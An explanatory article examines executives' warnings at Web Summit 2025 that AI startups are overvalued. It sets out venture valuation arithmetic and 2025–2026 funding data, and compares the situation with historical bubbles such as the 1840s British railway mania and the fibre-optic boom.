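# AI executives' warnings of a bubble at Web Summit in Lisbon

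## What the executives told CNBC in Lisbon

In November 2025 the heads of several technology companies told CNBC, the American business news channel, that investors were overpaying for artificial intelligence. Two of them sell AI products themselves. Jarek Kutylowski runs DeepL, a German translation company, and Hovhannes Avoyan runs Picsart, which makes photo and video editing software. Both spoke on 11 November at Web Summit, an annual technology conference in Lisbon, and raised the question of whether AI had become a financial bubble. Bubble fears were in focus again on the last day of the 2026 conference, according to Euronews' *AI bubble and financial crisis fears in focus* (2026).

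Web Summit is a trade gathering that some people call the "Davos for geeks". Its organisers expected more than 70,000 visitors over four days in 2025, including 2,500 startups (young companies that aim to grow very fast) and 1,000 investors, according to The Star's preview, *Global tech tensions overshadow Web Summit's AI and robots* (2025). Many founders go there to meet potential investors, so it is an unusual place to complain about the price of startups.

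Kutylowski's warning was mild. He called valuations, the prices investors put on whole companies, "pretty exaggerated here and there" and saw "signs of a bubble on the horizon", according to an account of the CNBC interviews in The American Bazaar, a US news site. His wording leaves room for many companies to be fairly priced and implies that the bubble had not yet arrived.

Avoyan was blunter, telling CNBC he was concerned that many AI companies were raising money at "tremendous valuations" without any revenue. He said the market was also putting a value on smaller startups that had "just some noise and vibe revenue". The phrase refers to companies that win investors' backing with minimal sales. It plays on "vibe coding", which means having an AI model write software for someone who lacks deep technical skill. (Other people use "vibe revenue" for sales that come from curiosity and trials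 and may never recur.) Investors can spot a lack of sales more easily than sales that are too small or unreliable to judge a company's future by.

### How investors arrive at a valuation

Most of the companies Avoyan had in mind depend on venture capital. A venture capital fund collects money from pension funds, university endowments and rich families and buys stakes in young companies. It accepts that many of them will fail, because one or two great successes can cover all the losses.

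Startups raise this money in rounds, months or years apart, and in each round the founders and the new investors agree on a price per share. Suppose investors pay $100 million for new shares that make up 10% of the company. At that price, all the shares together come to $1 billion ($100 million divided by 0.10), so the company is said to be worth $1 billion. But the other 90% of the shares did not change hands, and the price was negotiated with a handful of buyers, usually the ones who liked the company best. The valuation then stands until the next round, whereas the price of a share on a stock exchange changes throughout the trading day.

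A startup that takes in $50 million a year from customers and spends $80 million has revenue but no profit. Investors may still have good reason to buy into it, or into a company with no revenue at all, because they are paying for profits that may come later. If a startup has a one in twenty chance of becoming worth $20 billion, and will otherwise be worth nothing, its average outcome is $1 billion. Investors have to wait for their money, so a valuation somewhat below that is defensible even before the first customer arrives. If the true chance is one in a hundred, the average is only $200 million, and an investor who values the company at $1 billion is paying five times too much. Investors cannot tell from the accounts of a two-year-old company which chance is right. Avoyan's observation is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it does not establish that the prices were wrong.

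A bubble is a period in which prices stay well above what the assets can be expected to earn because buyers hope to resell at a higher price. That hope matters as much to the definition as the high prices. Someone who buys into a startup at a $1 billion valuation only because another fund will probably buy at $2 billion next year needs no opinion about the startup's eventual profits. This works as long as new buyers keep appearing. An honest mistake about future profits can push prices just as high, which is one reason people looking at the same valuations disagree about whether to call them a bubble.

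### The companies behind the remarks

DeepL sells translation and writing software, mainly to businesses, and competes with Google Translate. Kutylowski founded it in 2017. Its latest announced funding round was in May 2024, when investors led by the venture firm Index Ventures put in $300 million at a valuation of $2 billion. That was double its January 2023 valuation, when it raised $100 million, as NBC New York reported. If the $2 billion includes their own money, the 2024 investors bought about 15% of the company.

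Part of that $300 million went to early investors who were selling shares, including the Swiss fund b2venture, rather than to DeepL. Kutylowski said the company did not need so much extra capital but wanted the backing of investors who specialise in older startups. He described the $2 billion valuation at the time as "pretty moderate", but acknowledged that private companies are valued more highly relative to their sales than public ones.

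DeepL (2024) said it had more than 100,000 customers among businesses, governments and other organisations, including the German railway Deutsche Bahn, but did not disclose its revenue. A year later its chief revenue officer said it had more than 200,000 business customers. By October 2025 DeepL was reportedly talking to advisers about a US stock market listing at up to $5 billion, according to a Reuters story carried by the radio station WKZO.

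Picsart's last big funding round was in August 2021, before the release of ChatGPT set off the AI boom. The company raised $130 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion, in a round led by a fund of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. Picsart reported more than 150 million monthly users and an annual revenue run rate of over $100 million. A run rate projects a full year's sales from a shorter period, so it can overstate actual revenue if sales are uneven. On that figure, investors valued Picsart at about ten times its annual sales. Avoyan was comparing startups that had almost no sales with a company that had needed nine years and a very large audience to reach its valuation.

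Most of the venture money in 2025 went to a third group, the developers of the largest AI models. A report that the venture firm Accel published in the week of Web Summit put them on course for nearly 60% of all venture funding that year, up from about 25% in 2023, according to The VC Notebook's *VC Weekly #16*. OpenAI alone accounted for $40 billion. The smaller startups with hardly any sales that Avoyan singled out therefore received a minority of the money, though they may well make up a majority of the companies.

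### Who else spoke, and to whom

CNBC also quoted four other people:

- David Risher, chief executive of the ride-hailing company Lyft, which uses AI but does not live by selling it.
- Francois Chadwick, finance chief of Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI models for businesses.
- Philippe Botteri, a partner at Accel.
- Ben Harburg, an investor at Novo Capital.

Chadwick, a former acting finance chief of Uber according to Data Phoenix, had joined Cohere as it raised $500 million at a valuation of $6.8 billion. A further $100 million brought its valuation to about $7 billion in September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025). CNBC therefore interviewed both sellers and buyers of shares in AI companies.

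Kutylowski saw signs of a bubble still to come, while Risher told CNBC that "we are absolutely in a financial bubble". Risher was nevertheless the more optimistic of the two. He expected the data centres and AI models to stay useful for a long time whatever happened to investors, and he saw danger only on "the financial side". He attributed the bubble to nobody wanting to be left behind by such an important technology. That motive differs slightly from hoping to resell at a profit, though it can push up prices in much the same way. Avoyan objected to the funding of particular companies that had little to show for themselves, which does not imply that AI as a whole is overpriced.

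Laura Chambers, chief executive of Firefox maker Mozilla, and Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the IT services company Cognizant, gave their opinions to the magazine Fortune, though they are often mistakenly included among CNBC's interviewees. The American Bazaar placed their comments directly after Avoyan's without mentioning Fortune, so its readers would naturally assume that all the comments came from one set of interviews.

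The mix-up matters because most of the executives Fortune interviewed did not see a plain bubble. For *Tech execs admit AI is a bubble*, Fortune editor Jim Edwards (2025) asked a dozen executives at the conference whether AI spending was sustainable. Chambers and Hodjat were among the minority who saw a plain bubble. About half of the others saw a bubble from which strong companies would emerge, and the rest denied there was one, arguing that customers wanted more AI than suppliers could deliver. Edwards wrote that few people in the hall seemed worried. He also included Risher's remarks, crediting CNBC, and placed him in the second group.

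Avoyan was talking about companies with almost no sales, but Chambers's argument was about profit and applies even to companies with billions of dollars in sales. Chambers told Fortune that AI companies were running at a massive loss and would have to find a way to make money. Hodjat instead thought that large language models were becoming a commodity, a product that buyers can get from many sellers at a low price, while their developers still drew most of the investment.

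### Why the remarks were news

CNBC found the interviews notable because earlier worries about AI valuations had come from investors and leaders in finance. A week before, on a panel in Hong Kong, Goldman Sachs chief executive David Solomon had said that share prices were likely to drop 10% to 20% at some point in the next 12 to 24 months. On the same panel, Morgan Stanley chief executive Ted Pick said that people should welcome drops of 10% to 15% that were not caused by an economic shock, according to Axios' *Wall Street CEOs warn of market drop ahead* (2025). Both men were speaking about share markets in general, not about AI specifically or about startups, whose shares do not trade on an exchange.

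Michael Burry, an investor who made his fortune betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, had targeted AI more directly. He had disclosed options that would pay off if two of the most popular AI stocks fell: Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, and Palantir, which sells data analysis software. In the week of the conference, he also accused the big cloud companies of overstating their profits.

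The divide between nervous financiers and confident technologists was never that clear, though. Quartz's *Is the AI boom actually a bubble?* opens its list of executives' opinions with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who had said in mid-August that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. Meanwhile, Michigan Public (2025) reported that Mary Callahan Erdoes of the bank JPMorgan Chase called the bubble idea "a crazy concept", and that the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz saw no sign of a bubble in supply and demand. CNBC's framing overstates what was new in Lisbon, which was that the heads of two mid-sized companies that sell AI products criticised, on the record, the prices investors paid for companies much like their own.

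### The stock market that week

Share prices were already unsettled when the conference opened. American indexes had just recorded their first weekly loss in four weeks, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 11/7/2025* (2025). On the day of the interviews, SoftBank, the investor behind Picsart's 2021 round, announced that it had sold all its Nvidia shares for $5.8 billion. The news jolted markets and revived talk that AI enthusiasm had peaked, according to Tuoi Tre News' *SoftBank's $5.8 billion Nvidia stake sale stirs fresh AI bubble fears* (2025). However, SoftBank was still investing in AI and wanted the cash for its bet on OpenAI.

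The sharpest fall came on Thursday 13 November, when Nvidia lost 3.6%, Palantir 6.5% and the server maker Super Micro Computer 7.4%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Wall Street drops to one of its worst days since April* (2025). On Friday morning prices dropped steeply again but recovered within hours. The closing figures come from that story and from Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 11/14/2025* (2025).

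| Index | Thursday 13 November | Friday 14 November | Whole week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite (heavy in technology) | −2.3% | +0.1% | −0.5% |
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.7% | −0.1% | +0.1% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average (30 large US companies) | −1.7% | −0.7% | +0.3% |

The week was much better for stocks than Thursday's news alone suggested. The Nasdaq had gained about 1.7% between Monday and Wednesday, so Thursday's fall wiped out that gain and a little more. The Dow had set a record on Wednesday.

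It is also unclear how much of the fall was due to AI. Edwards linked it to Burry's accusation. BNN Bloomberg described general unease about how far AI shares had risen, with comparisons to the internet share bubble that burst in 2000. It also attributed the fall to traders' growing doubts that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would cut interest rates in December. Traders put the chance of a cut at about 52%, down from nearly 70% a week earlier. Lower interest rates tend to raise share prices generally. Shares with no connection to AI also fell on Thursday, and doubts about interest rates explain that better than doubts about AI.

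## The case that AI startups are overpriced

Laura Chambers of Mozilla gave Fortune's Edwards two reasons to distrust the prices of AI companies, including ones far more established than those Avoyan had in mind. With AI, she could now build an app in four hours that would once have taken her six months. People were therefore building a great many things, a lot of them junk, and she expected only some of them to last. Even a popular product may not earn much if somebody else can copy it within hours.

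Her other argument was about AI companies' losses. Investors tolerate early losses at ordinary software companies because supplying one more customer costs almost nothing. An AI product, however, needs expensive computing power every time someone uses it. If customers pay less than that computing costs, growth increases the loss, and the company has to raise its prices and risk losing customers. Growth can eliminate losses that come from research or from training new models. Chambers did not distinguish between these two kinds of loss.

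Nicolas Sauvage, who runs the venture fund TDK Ventures, told Edwards that AI companies could turn on the "revenue tap" whenever they wanted but were under no pressure to yet. That may be true of the few companies that customers cannot easily replace, but a company with dozens of cheap imitators cannot raise its prices much.

Babak Hodjat of Cognizant thought that large language models were becoming a commodity and that making them bigger was bringing smaller and smaller gains. He cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released a model comparable to ChatGPT, by his account for a fraction of the cost. Many business tasks did not need a huge model. The models' developers still had to keep raising money for computing power and data, and investors valued them on the assumption that bigger models were always better.

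Chambers and Hodjat make a stronger case together than either does alone. If apps are easy to copy and models are easy to swap, competition pushes down the price of both, and customers get most of the benefit. AI could then be as useful as its enthusiasts believe while the companies that make it earn little.

Ali Ghodsi, chief executive of the data software company Databricks, told a Fortune conference in December 2025 that fierce competition was turning AI models into a low-margin commodity, but he expected applications that do specific work, such as drug discovery, to make good money. He called companies worth billions of dollars with zero revenue "clearly a bubble" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *CEO of a $134 billion software giant blasts companies*). He said some venture capitalists had told him privately that they might be better off financially if they took six months off.

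Investors who avoided AI startups because of the bubble warnings would have missed large gains. The *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly survey by a data firm and the American venture capital trade body, reports that the valuation of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rose from $350 billion to $900 billion in three months of early 2026. This doesn't refute Ghodsi, who was talking about companies without sales, or Hodjat, since a higher price cannot show that the earlier price was too low.

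### What a price of 500 times revenue requires

Suppose investors value a startup at $1 billion when it sells $2 million a year. They are paying 500 times revenue. Suppose they want to earn 30% a year for the risk, and that in five years, when growth has slowed, buyers will pay 10 times revenue for the company. (Picsart's investors paid about that in 2021.)

- The company must be worth $1 billion × 1.3⁵, or about $3.71 billion, after five years.
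- At 10 times revenue, it needs sales of about $371 million.
- Sales must therefore multiply by about 186 in five years, which means growth of roughly 184% a year.

Year by year, sales go from $2 million to about $6 million, $16 million, $46 million, $131 million and finally $371 million. The early increases are not extreme by AI standards. Cursor, a tool that helps programmers write code, reached $500 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions) in June 2025, five times its January level, according to *AI valuations are verging on the unhinged* (2025). Juan Pablo Ortega, who founded the payments startup Yuno, complained at Web Summit's Qatar edition in 2026 that investors were comparing firms like his with AI companies growing 1,000% a year, according to Fox Business' *AI leaders argue software will adapt — not die*. The later increases are harder.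 In the fifth year, the startup has to add $240 million of sales, 120 times its total sales in the year investors bought in.

The calculation also leaves out dilution. A startup that grows this fast usually sells new shares, which shrinks earlier investors' stakes. If later rounds take 40% of the company, the first investors need the startup to reach sales of about $619 million, or grow 215% a year. The assumed price at the end matters even more. Nasdaq stocks traded at a little under five times revenue in mid-2025. At five times revenue, the startup needs $743 million of sales even without dilution.

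Perplexity, an AI search company, resembles the example. In 2024 it had revenue of $34 million and burned about $65 million of cash. Investors reportedly valued it at nearly $14 billion in 2025, more than 400 times its 2024 revenue. On the assumptions above, it would need about $5.2 billion of sales within five years. Using the previous year's revenue is a little unfair to a fast-growing company, but even if Perplexity's sales had doubled by the time of the round, investors were paying about 200 times revenue, which is still a very high price.

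### What investors paid in 2025 and 2026

AI companies took 65.4% of American venture money in 2025, up from 50.9% a year earlier, according to NVCA (2026). In the first half of 2026 their share was 86%, or $356 billion of $413 billion, though they made up only about 43% of the deals. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) gives a lower share, 82.7%, for the first nine months.

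AI's share of venture capital is lower worldwide. OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) also found that deals above $100 million made up about 73% of the AI money. For the third quarter of 2026, the data firm Crunchbase put AI's share at 64%, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). Total funding fell 25% from the previous quarter, yet a record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more.

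All these shares depend on what counts as an AI company. PitchBook includes the payments company Stripe and the payroll company Rippling, among others. Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) puts AI at just over a quarter of world venture funding in 2025, less than half the OECD's figure. Even by Bain's count, AI's share nearly quadrupled in two years.

Valuations are better evidence of overpricing than the amount of money invested. Investors label funding rounds with letters, from Series A for young companies to D and beyond for mature ones. PitchBook and NVCA reported these median valuations for the first half of 2026, not counting the money raised in each round.

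| Round | AI companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Series A | $83 million | $44 million |
| Series B | $267 million | $134 million |
| Series C | $648 million | $398 million |
| Series D and later | $4,250 million | $644 million |

Investors thus paid nearly twice as much for a typical young AI company as for another startup at the same stage. Faster growth could justify that. The rise in valuations since 2021, when venture prices last peaked, is more worrying. Across all startups, the median valuation had more than doubled in the earliest and latest rounds, and had risen by 83% to 95% in the rounds between. Prices in 2021 could be partly justified by very low interest rates, which make distant profits worth more today. In 2026 rates were much higher, and PitchBook and NVCA attributed the rise mainly to expectations about AI.

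The 2021 prices did not hold up well. At the end of 2025, 41% of American unicorns, private companies valued at $1 billion or more, had last raised money in 2022 or earlier, according to the *Q4 2025 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). Many had chosen not to go public because private money was plentiful, and those that could not raise more have since lost much of their value. Several companies that recently went public sold their shares for less than private investors had last paid.

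The most startling valuations can overstate what investors paid, because investors often buy in tranches, or instalments at different prices, and the company announces only the highest valuation. For example, a fund that pays $20 million at a valuation of $400 million and soon afterwards $80 million at $2 billion gets almost 9% of the company for $100 million, an average valuation of about $1.1 billion. Gimlet Labs announced a valuation of about $3 billion in 2026, 16 times its previous one, after a round in three tranches, according to The Information's *Gimlet's Three-Tranche Deal Reveals AI Funding Frenzy*. Investors who bought early in such deals may have overpaid by much less than the headlines suggest.

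### What became of the companies without revenue

Thinking Machines Lab was the standard example of excess in 2025. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's technology chief, reportedly raised $2 billion for it at a $10 billion valuation in its first round, before it had any revenue or much of a strategy. Investors were paying for her team of former OpenAI researchers. The company released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026 and let anyone download it (Wheatley, 2026, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access*). By November a third of the team had left, some of them for Meta (Стаценко, *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*). The company was nevertheless preparing to raise another $5 billion at a valuation of about $40 billion, four times that of its first round.

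Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI researcher Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has had even less to sell. It raised $2 billion in 2025 at a $32 billion valuation with no revenue and no product, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. In July 2026 Nvidia committed a further $5 billion, though the startup said it had no plans to sell AI products soon, according to *报道：英伟达将向Ilya Sutskever的AI研究实验室投资50亿美元*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the startup's total funding at $7 billion and suggested that a first model might be close. The $5 billion round tied with one raised by Ghodsi's Databricks as the largest of the third quarter.

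Nvidia was also likely to provide about half the money in the Thinking Machines talks (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*). Safe Superintelligence planned to use Nvidia's money to expand its computing power tenfold (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Ghodsi had predicted that circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that then buys its products, would be "much, much, much worse" within 12 months, and these deals fit his prediction. They also make the valuations harder to trust, because a supplier that expects chip orders in return can afford to pay more for a stake than an ordinary investor.

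The newest of these bets is Flapping Airplanes, a research lab founded in late 2025 that is trying to train AI with less data and computing power. It raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a $6 billion valuation, four times its January valuation, according to *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the lab succeeds, it will support Hodjat's point, because cheaper training would undercut the companies that investors value for their size.

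Cursor, by contrast, had customers first. In the first half of 2026 the rocket company SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, announced that it would buy the four-year-old startup for $60 billion. That was 120 times Cursor's recurring revenue of June 2025, though the multiple would be lower at the time of the deal if sales had kept growing. The risk that Cursor is overpriced has passed from its investors to SpaceX's shareholders, who need it to earn enough to justify that price.

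AI startups now commonly buy other startups, with 195 such purchases in 2026 by early October, according to Dina (2026) in *AI startups drive Europe's best funding quarter in four years*. If the buyer pays with its own highly valued shares, the sale can seem to confirm the seller's valuation even when both companies are valued too highly.

Of the four, only Cursor is known to have had sales before it reached its highest price. Investors put more money into the other three mainly because of what their researchers might achieve. All four are also famous, and a fair sample would include companies that nobody writes about any more. A private company in trouble can avoid a lower valuation for years by not raising money. When it does raise, it can keep the terms secret. JPMorgan's Ginger Chambless wrote in the PitchBook and NVCA survey that undisclosed terms were unusually common among startups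 without a strong AI story. If many AI startups were losing value in late 2026, outsiders would probably not know it yet.

### Whether a few winners can pay for the rest

Investors and founders at the Qatar conference mostly conceded that valuations were stretched. Andrey Khusid, whose software company Miro was valued at $17 billion, called them "crazy" and expected them to return to normal within two years. But many also thought that most AI startups would fail and that the survivors would be hugely successful. This is the usual defence of venture capital, and it is sound but incomplete.

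The price a fund pays still matters, though. Suppose a fund divides its money equally among 20 startups, all at the same valuation. Nineteen become worthless, and one is worth $6 billion after ten years. The results below ignore fees and dilution.

| Valuation when the fund bought | Return on the winner | Return on the whole fund | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 60 times | 3 times | +11.6% |
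| $200 million | 30 times | 1.5 times | +4.1% |
| $400 million | 15 times | 0.75 times | −2.8% |

Doubling the entry price halves the fund's final value, as it would for an investor who owned only the winner. So the defence works at 2026 prices only if the winners are bigger or more numerous than they used to be.

Some startup exits are bigger now. A fund that split its money equally among 20 startups, each valued at $400 million, would make 7.5 times its money if one became worth $60 billion, as Cursor was to SpaceX, and the rest failed. SpaceX listed at $1.7 trillion, and PitchBook and NVCA expected its listing and those planned by OpenAI and Anthropic to produce more value than all American venture-backed exits since 2000. They also warned that a large portion of investors would get nothing from these deals. More than 10,000 American startups were on course to raise their first venture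 round in 2026. If ten of them became as valuable as Cursor, a fund that picked 20 at random would have about a 2% chance of owning a stake in one. Good investors do better than random, but they can't all invest in the same ten companies.

Most of the money went into large rounds rather than small bets of this kind. Five companies took $195.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to the *Q1 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), and rounds of at least $100 million took 87.5% of the total over the half-year. An investor who buys into Anthropic at $900 billion cannot hope to make 60 times the money, since the company would have to be worth $54 trillion. That investor needs Anthropic in particular to do well and cannot rely on a few huge wins to make up for a mistake.

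The winners can make up for investors' losses on other companies only if they become valuable enough to cover what everybody paid. At the end of 2025, the latest valuations of the AI companies that PitchBook tracked totaled $3.3 trillion. For their owners to earn 15% a year for five years, half the return in the earlier example, those companies would have to be worth about $6.6 trillion together. At 10 times revenue, they would need about $660 billion in annual sales.

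## The case that a financial bubble can leave something useful behind

In CNBC's *‘Vibe revenue’* (2025), David Risher took the view that AI investors could lose a great deal of money and still pay for things that other people keep using. Edwards adds that he thought the companies inside the bubble were learning skills that would matter long after it.

Dan Gardner, who runs the digital agency Code & Theory, told Edwards that AI both was and wasn't a bubble. He expected a tremendous amount of capital to be wasted, as in the internet crash of 2000, but he said that Amazon and Google had also come out of that period. That is little comfort to the people who lost money. Google did not sell shares to the public until after the crash, and Amazon's shares fell from $113 to $6.

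Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, recalled that decline at a conference in Turin in October 2025, a month before Web Summit. He called the AI boom an "industrial bubble", which he said can be good for society, unlike a financial bubble such as the banking crisis of 2008, according to Female Invest's *Jeff Bezos hails AI boom as ‘good’ kind of bubble*, a reprint from the Financial Times. He gave the examples of fibre-optic cables from the 1990s, which outlasted many of the companies that laid them, and that decade's biotech boom, which produced life-saving drugs. Listed biotech companies ran up more than $40 billion of net losses in that boom, as Paoli (2025) noted in *Jeff Bezos agrees with OpenAI’s Sam Altman*.

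Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, was more enthusiastic still. "Bubbles are great. May the bubbles continue," he told Thornhill (2025) in *AI's double bubble trouble*. He argued that they move masses of capital into new technology and infrastructure. Schmidt also expected AI investors to earn enormous returns in the long run. If he is right about the returns, today's prices are not too high and there is no bubble, so his point about infrastructure matters only if the investors are wrong.

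### How investors' losses can benefit other people

The argument has four steps:

1. Investors expect huge profits and fear missing them, so they fund more companies than the market can support, good and bad alike.
2. The companies build networks or data centres, and their staff learn how to run them.
3. Sales fall short of the forecasts. Some companies go bankrupt, and their owners lose most or all of their money.
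4. New owners buy the assets for much less than they cost to build. They have less money to earn back, so they can charge low prices, and customers find uses that were too expensive before.

Global Crossing, which went bankrupt in 2002, shows how large the discount can be. Its fibre network cost $15 billion to build and went on sale for $1.4 billion, according to Palazzo's *“Monster” Telecom Network Draining Oceans of Capital*. To earn 10% a year, an owner who had paid the full cost would need annual profits of $1.5 billion, while a buyer at the asking price would need $140 million.

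Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, gives the usual explanation of why it can take a bubble to get useful things built. Inventors soon face imitators, and competition passes most of the benefit to customers. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their new ideas between 1948 and 2001. Suppose a project costs $10 billion and creates $100 billion of value. At Nordhaus's average, the builder gets $3.7 billion back and loses $6.3 billion, while everybody else gains $96.3 billion. An overexcited investor might fund this project even though a sober one would turn it down.

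Nordhaus's figure is only an average, though, so not every loss is worthwhile. If the same $10 billion pays for something nobody wants, the investors lose it all and nobody else gains.

### British railways in the 1840s

Parliament had to approve each new British railway, and from 1845 to 1847 it approved nearly 8,600 miles of them. The network in 1844 was only 2,240 miles long. Railway spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, close to the national government's budget of about £50 million, according to Odlyzko (2010) in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*. Companies never built some of the approved lines, but by 1851 they had tripled the network to 6,890 miles.

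The new lines cost more and earned less than their promoters promised. The first two rows below come from *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012), and the third follows from them.

| Per mile of new line | Promised | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | about £20,000 | £30,000 to £40,000 |
| Annual revenue | about £2,000 | £1,000 to £1,500 |
| Revenue as a share of cost | 10% | 2.5% to 5% |

Even the 2.5% to 5% was revenue, not profit, because the companies still had to pay to run the trains. An index of railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. (Reuters' *There's no such thing as a 'good' bubble* (2025), an opinion column, puts the average fall at 85%.) The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in one line that rose from £50 to £120 and then fell to £20.

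The public did get its railways, and the network eventually grew to 20,000 miles or more. Investors had implicitly expected revenue to reach £60 million a year by about 1852, but it was only £15 million. By 1905 it was £109.4 million. The optimists were right about the technology but decades too early. To an investor who could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, a pound received after 60 years is worth only about a twentieth of a pound today.

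Britain might have got a better railway network without the mania. The historian William Quinn told Harford that the mania left the country with a very inefficient layout, whereas much of Europe had planned its lines centrally. The losses also put people off investing, and by 1860 almost nobody would buy ordinary railway shares, even though everybody wanted railways, according to *Railway mania of the 1860s*. Yet an earlier mania in the 1830s had paid off for investors who kept their shares, which helps explain why so many people trusted the next one.

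### Fibre-optic cable around 2000

Fordahl (2002) reported for the Associated Press that telecoms companies laid nearly 40 million miles of optical fibre in the United States and spent about $90 billion in five years. The cable routes were far shorter, because each cable holds many strands. Many people believed at the time that internet traffic was doubling every three months, or growing sixteenfold each year. Odlyzko counts this among the most destructive myths of the boom. Data use kept growing after the crash, but not nearly enough to fill the cables.

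In June 2001 only 5% of the fibre in the ground was active, according to the Deseret News. The waste was smaller than that figure suggests. The trade magazine Laser Focus World explained that the glass itself was cheap, and that carriers spent much more on digging and on the right to cross other people's land. It therefore made sense to lay spare strands while the trench was open.

Customers benefited quickly. The price of a fast link between Los Angeles and New York fell 89%, from $1.8 million a year in 2000 to $194,000 in 2002, according to figures published by the Richmond Fed, a branch of the US central bank. TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses* describes how creditors sold off the networks of bankrupt carriers, often for a fraction of their cost, and how the surviving carrier Level 3 bought many of them. Netflix and YouTube later relied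 on cables from the boom.

However, much of the fibre was never used. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that miles of cable from the 1990s had still never carried data years later, when companies were laying new fibre. Spare capacity is of little use if it is in the wrong place or its owner won't sell it.

### Whether crashes belong to the pattern

The economist Carlota Perez offered a general theory of such episodes in her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. She counts five technological revolutions since 1771. In each, investors pay for the new infrastructure over about 30 years, a period that ends in a frenzy and a crash. Governments then write new rules under public pressure, and the technology spreads through the whole economy in a "golden age", as the technology newsletter Stratechery summarises it.

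The theory is hard to test on five cases, particularly when their dates can be revised. The crash of 2000 first looked like the turning point of the computer revolution, but by 2019 Perez was saying the turning point was still under way and the golden age had not begun. She has since said of AI that she has never seen a golden age arrive without a collapse, according to the investment site Longport. She also thinks the benefits depend on what governments do after the crash, so they are less certain than Bezos implied.

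William Janeway, a venture investor who also teaches economics at Cambridge, considers what a bubble's money buys and whether it comes from shareholders or lenders. *In Search of the AI Bubble's Economic Fundamentals* (Janeway, 2025) describes railways, electricity and the internet as "productive bubbles", in which the builders went bust but the tracks and cables stayed in place. The claim that the builders went bust is too broad for Britain, where the major railways kept paying dividends after the mania, though at a lower level.

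Janeway's dates also show that the benefits can take decades to arrive. Construction of the first American railway began in 1828, but mail-order shopping, which he considers the railways' decisive application, did not start until 1872. Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but factories did not get the full benefit of electricity until the 1930s.

### Which AI assets would outlast a crash

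AI chips become outdated far sooner than railway tracks, which were still useful when mail-order shopping arrived 44 years later. Thornhill cites an estimate by the analysts Azeem Azhar and Nathan Warren that about a third of AI capital spending goes on short-lived assets such as chips, which stay useful for the most advanced work for only about three years. Older chips can still do easier jobs, but if a crash left them idle for five years, the next owner would get far less from them than Level 3 got from old fibre.

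AI companies may not have to wait that long, because some already have plenty of paying customers, as Cursor did. If one failed, a new owner could buy its chips cheaply and use them immediately. The analogy with fibre therefore works better if AI companies fail because they overpaid for equipment than if they fail because nobody wants the product.

Data centre buildings and grid connections should last much longer than chips. Like the trenches dug during the fibre boom, they let a new owner replace the equipment inside without starting again. But a data centre may be worth little if it is far from its customers or lacks enough power and cooling for newer chips.

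Risher also expected the models to last a long time, which is more doubtful. A model loses much of its commercial value when a rival releases a better or cheaper one, as Hodjat argued with the example of DeepSeek. The knowledge of how to build it lasts longer. Published methods remain available to everyone, as do models that anyone can download, such as Inkling from Thinking Machines. Methods that a company keeps secret survive mainly in the knowledge of its staff, who can take their skills to another employer.

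Odlyzko, whose research supplied most of the railway figures above, told Harford that he was unimpressed by comparisons between railways and AI, because people at least understood what a railway was supposed to do. His objection is fair when hopes of superintelligence are used to justify spending, but it is weaker against a coding tool that programmers already pay for.

### Why debt makes a crash worse

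Suppose a company spends $10 billion on data centres that turn out to be worth $5 billion. If shareholders paid for everything, they lose half their money, but the company owes them nothing and can carry on. If they put in only $2 billion and a bank lent the other $8 billion, the shareholders lose everything and the bank loses $3 billion. A bank that started with $5 billion of capital would have $2 billion left and would probably have to cut its lending, including to businesses unrelated to AI.

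Historical evidence broadly supports this distinction. *Bubbles, Credit, and Their Consequences* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2016) compared recessions in 17 rich countries from 1870 to 2006. In a normal recession, output per person fell by about 1% in the first year and was 7% above its starting level after five. After a share bubble, it fell by about 2% in the first year and was 4% above its starting level after five. After a housing bubble with rapid credit growth, it was still below its starting level five years later.

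For share bubbles alone, the amount of credit made no statistically significant difference to the recovery. But Equitable Growth's *Debt, equity, and differences among financial bubbles*, drawing on research by the same three economists, reports that share bubbles fuelled by debt do more harm than those without it. The evidence that housing bubbles do harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that debt makes share bubbles worse. Both comparisons use economy-wide credit growth, so they can't show what happens when the companies in the bubble do the borrowing.

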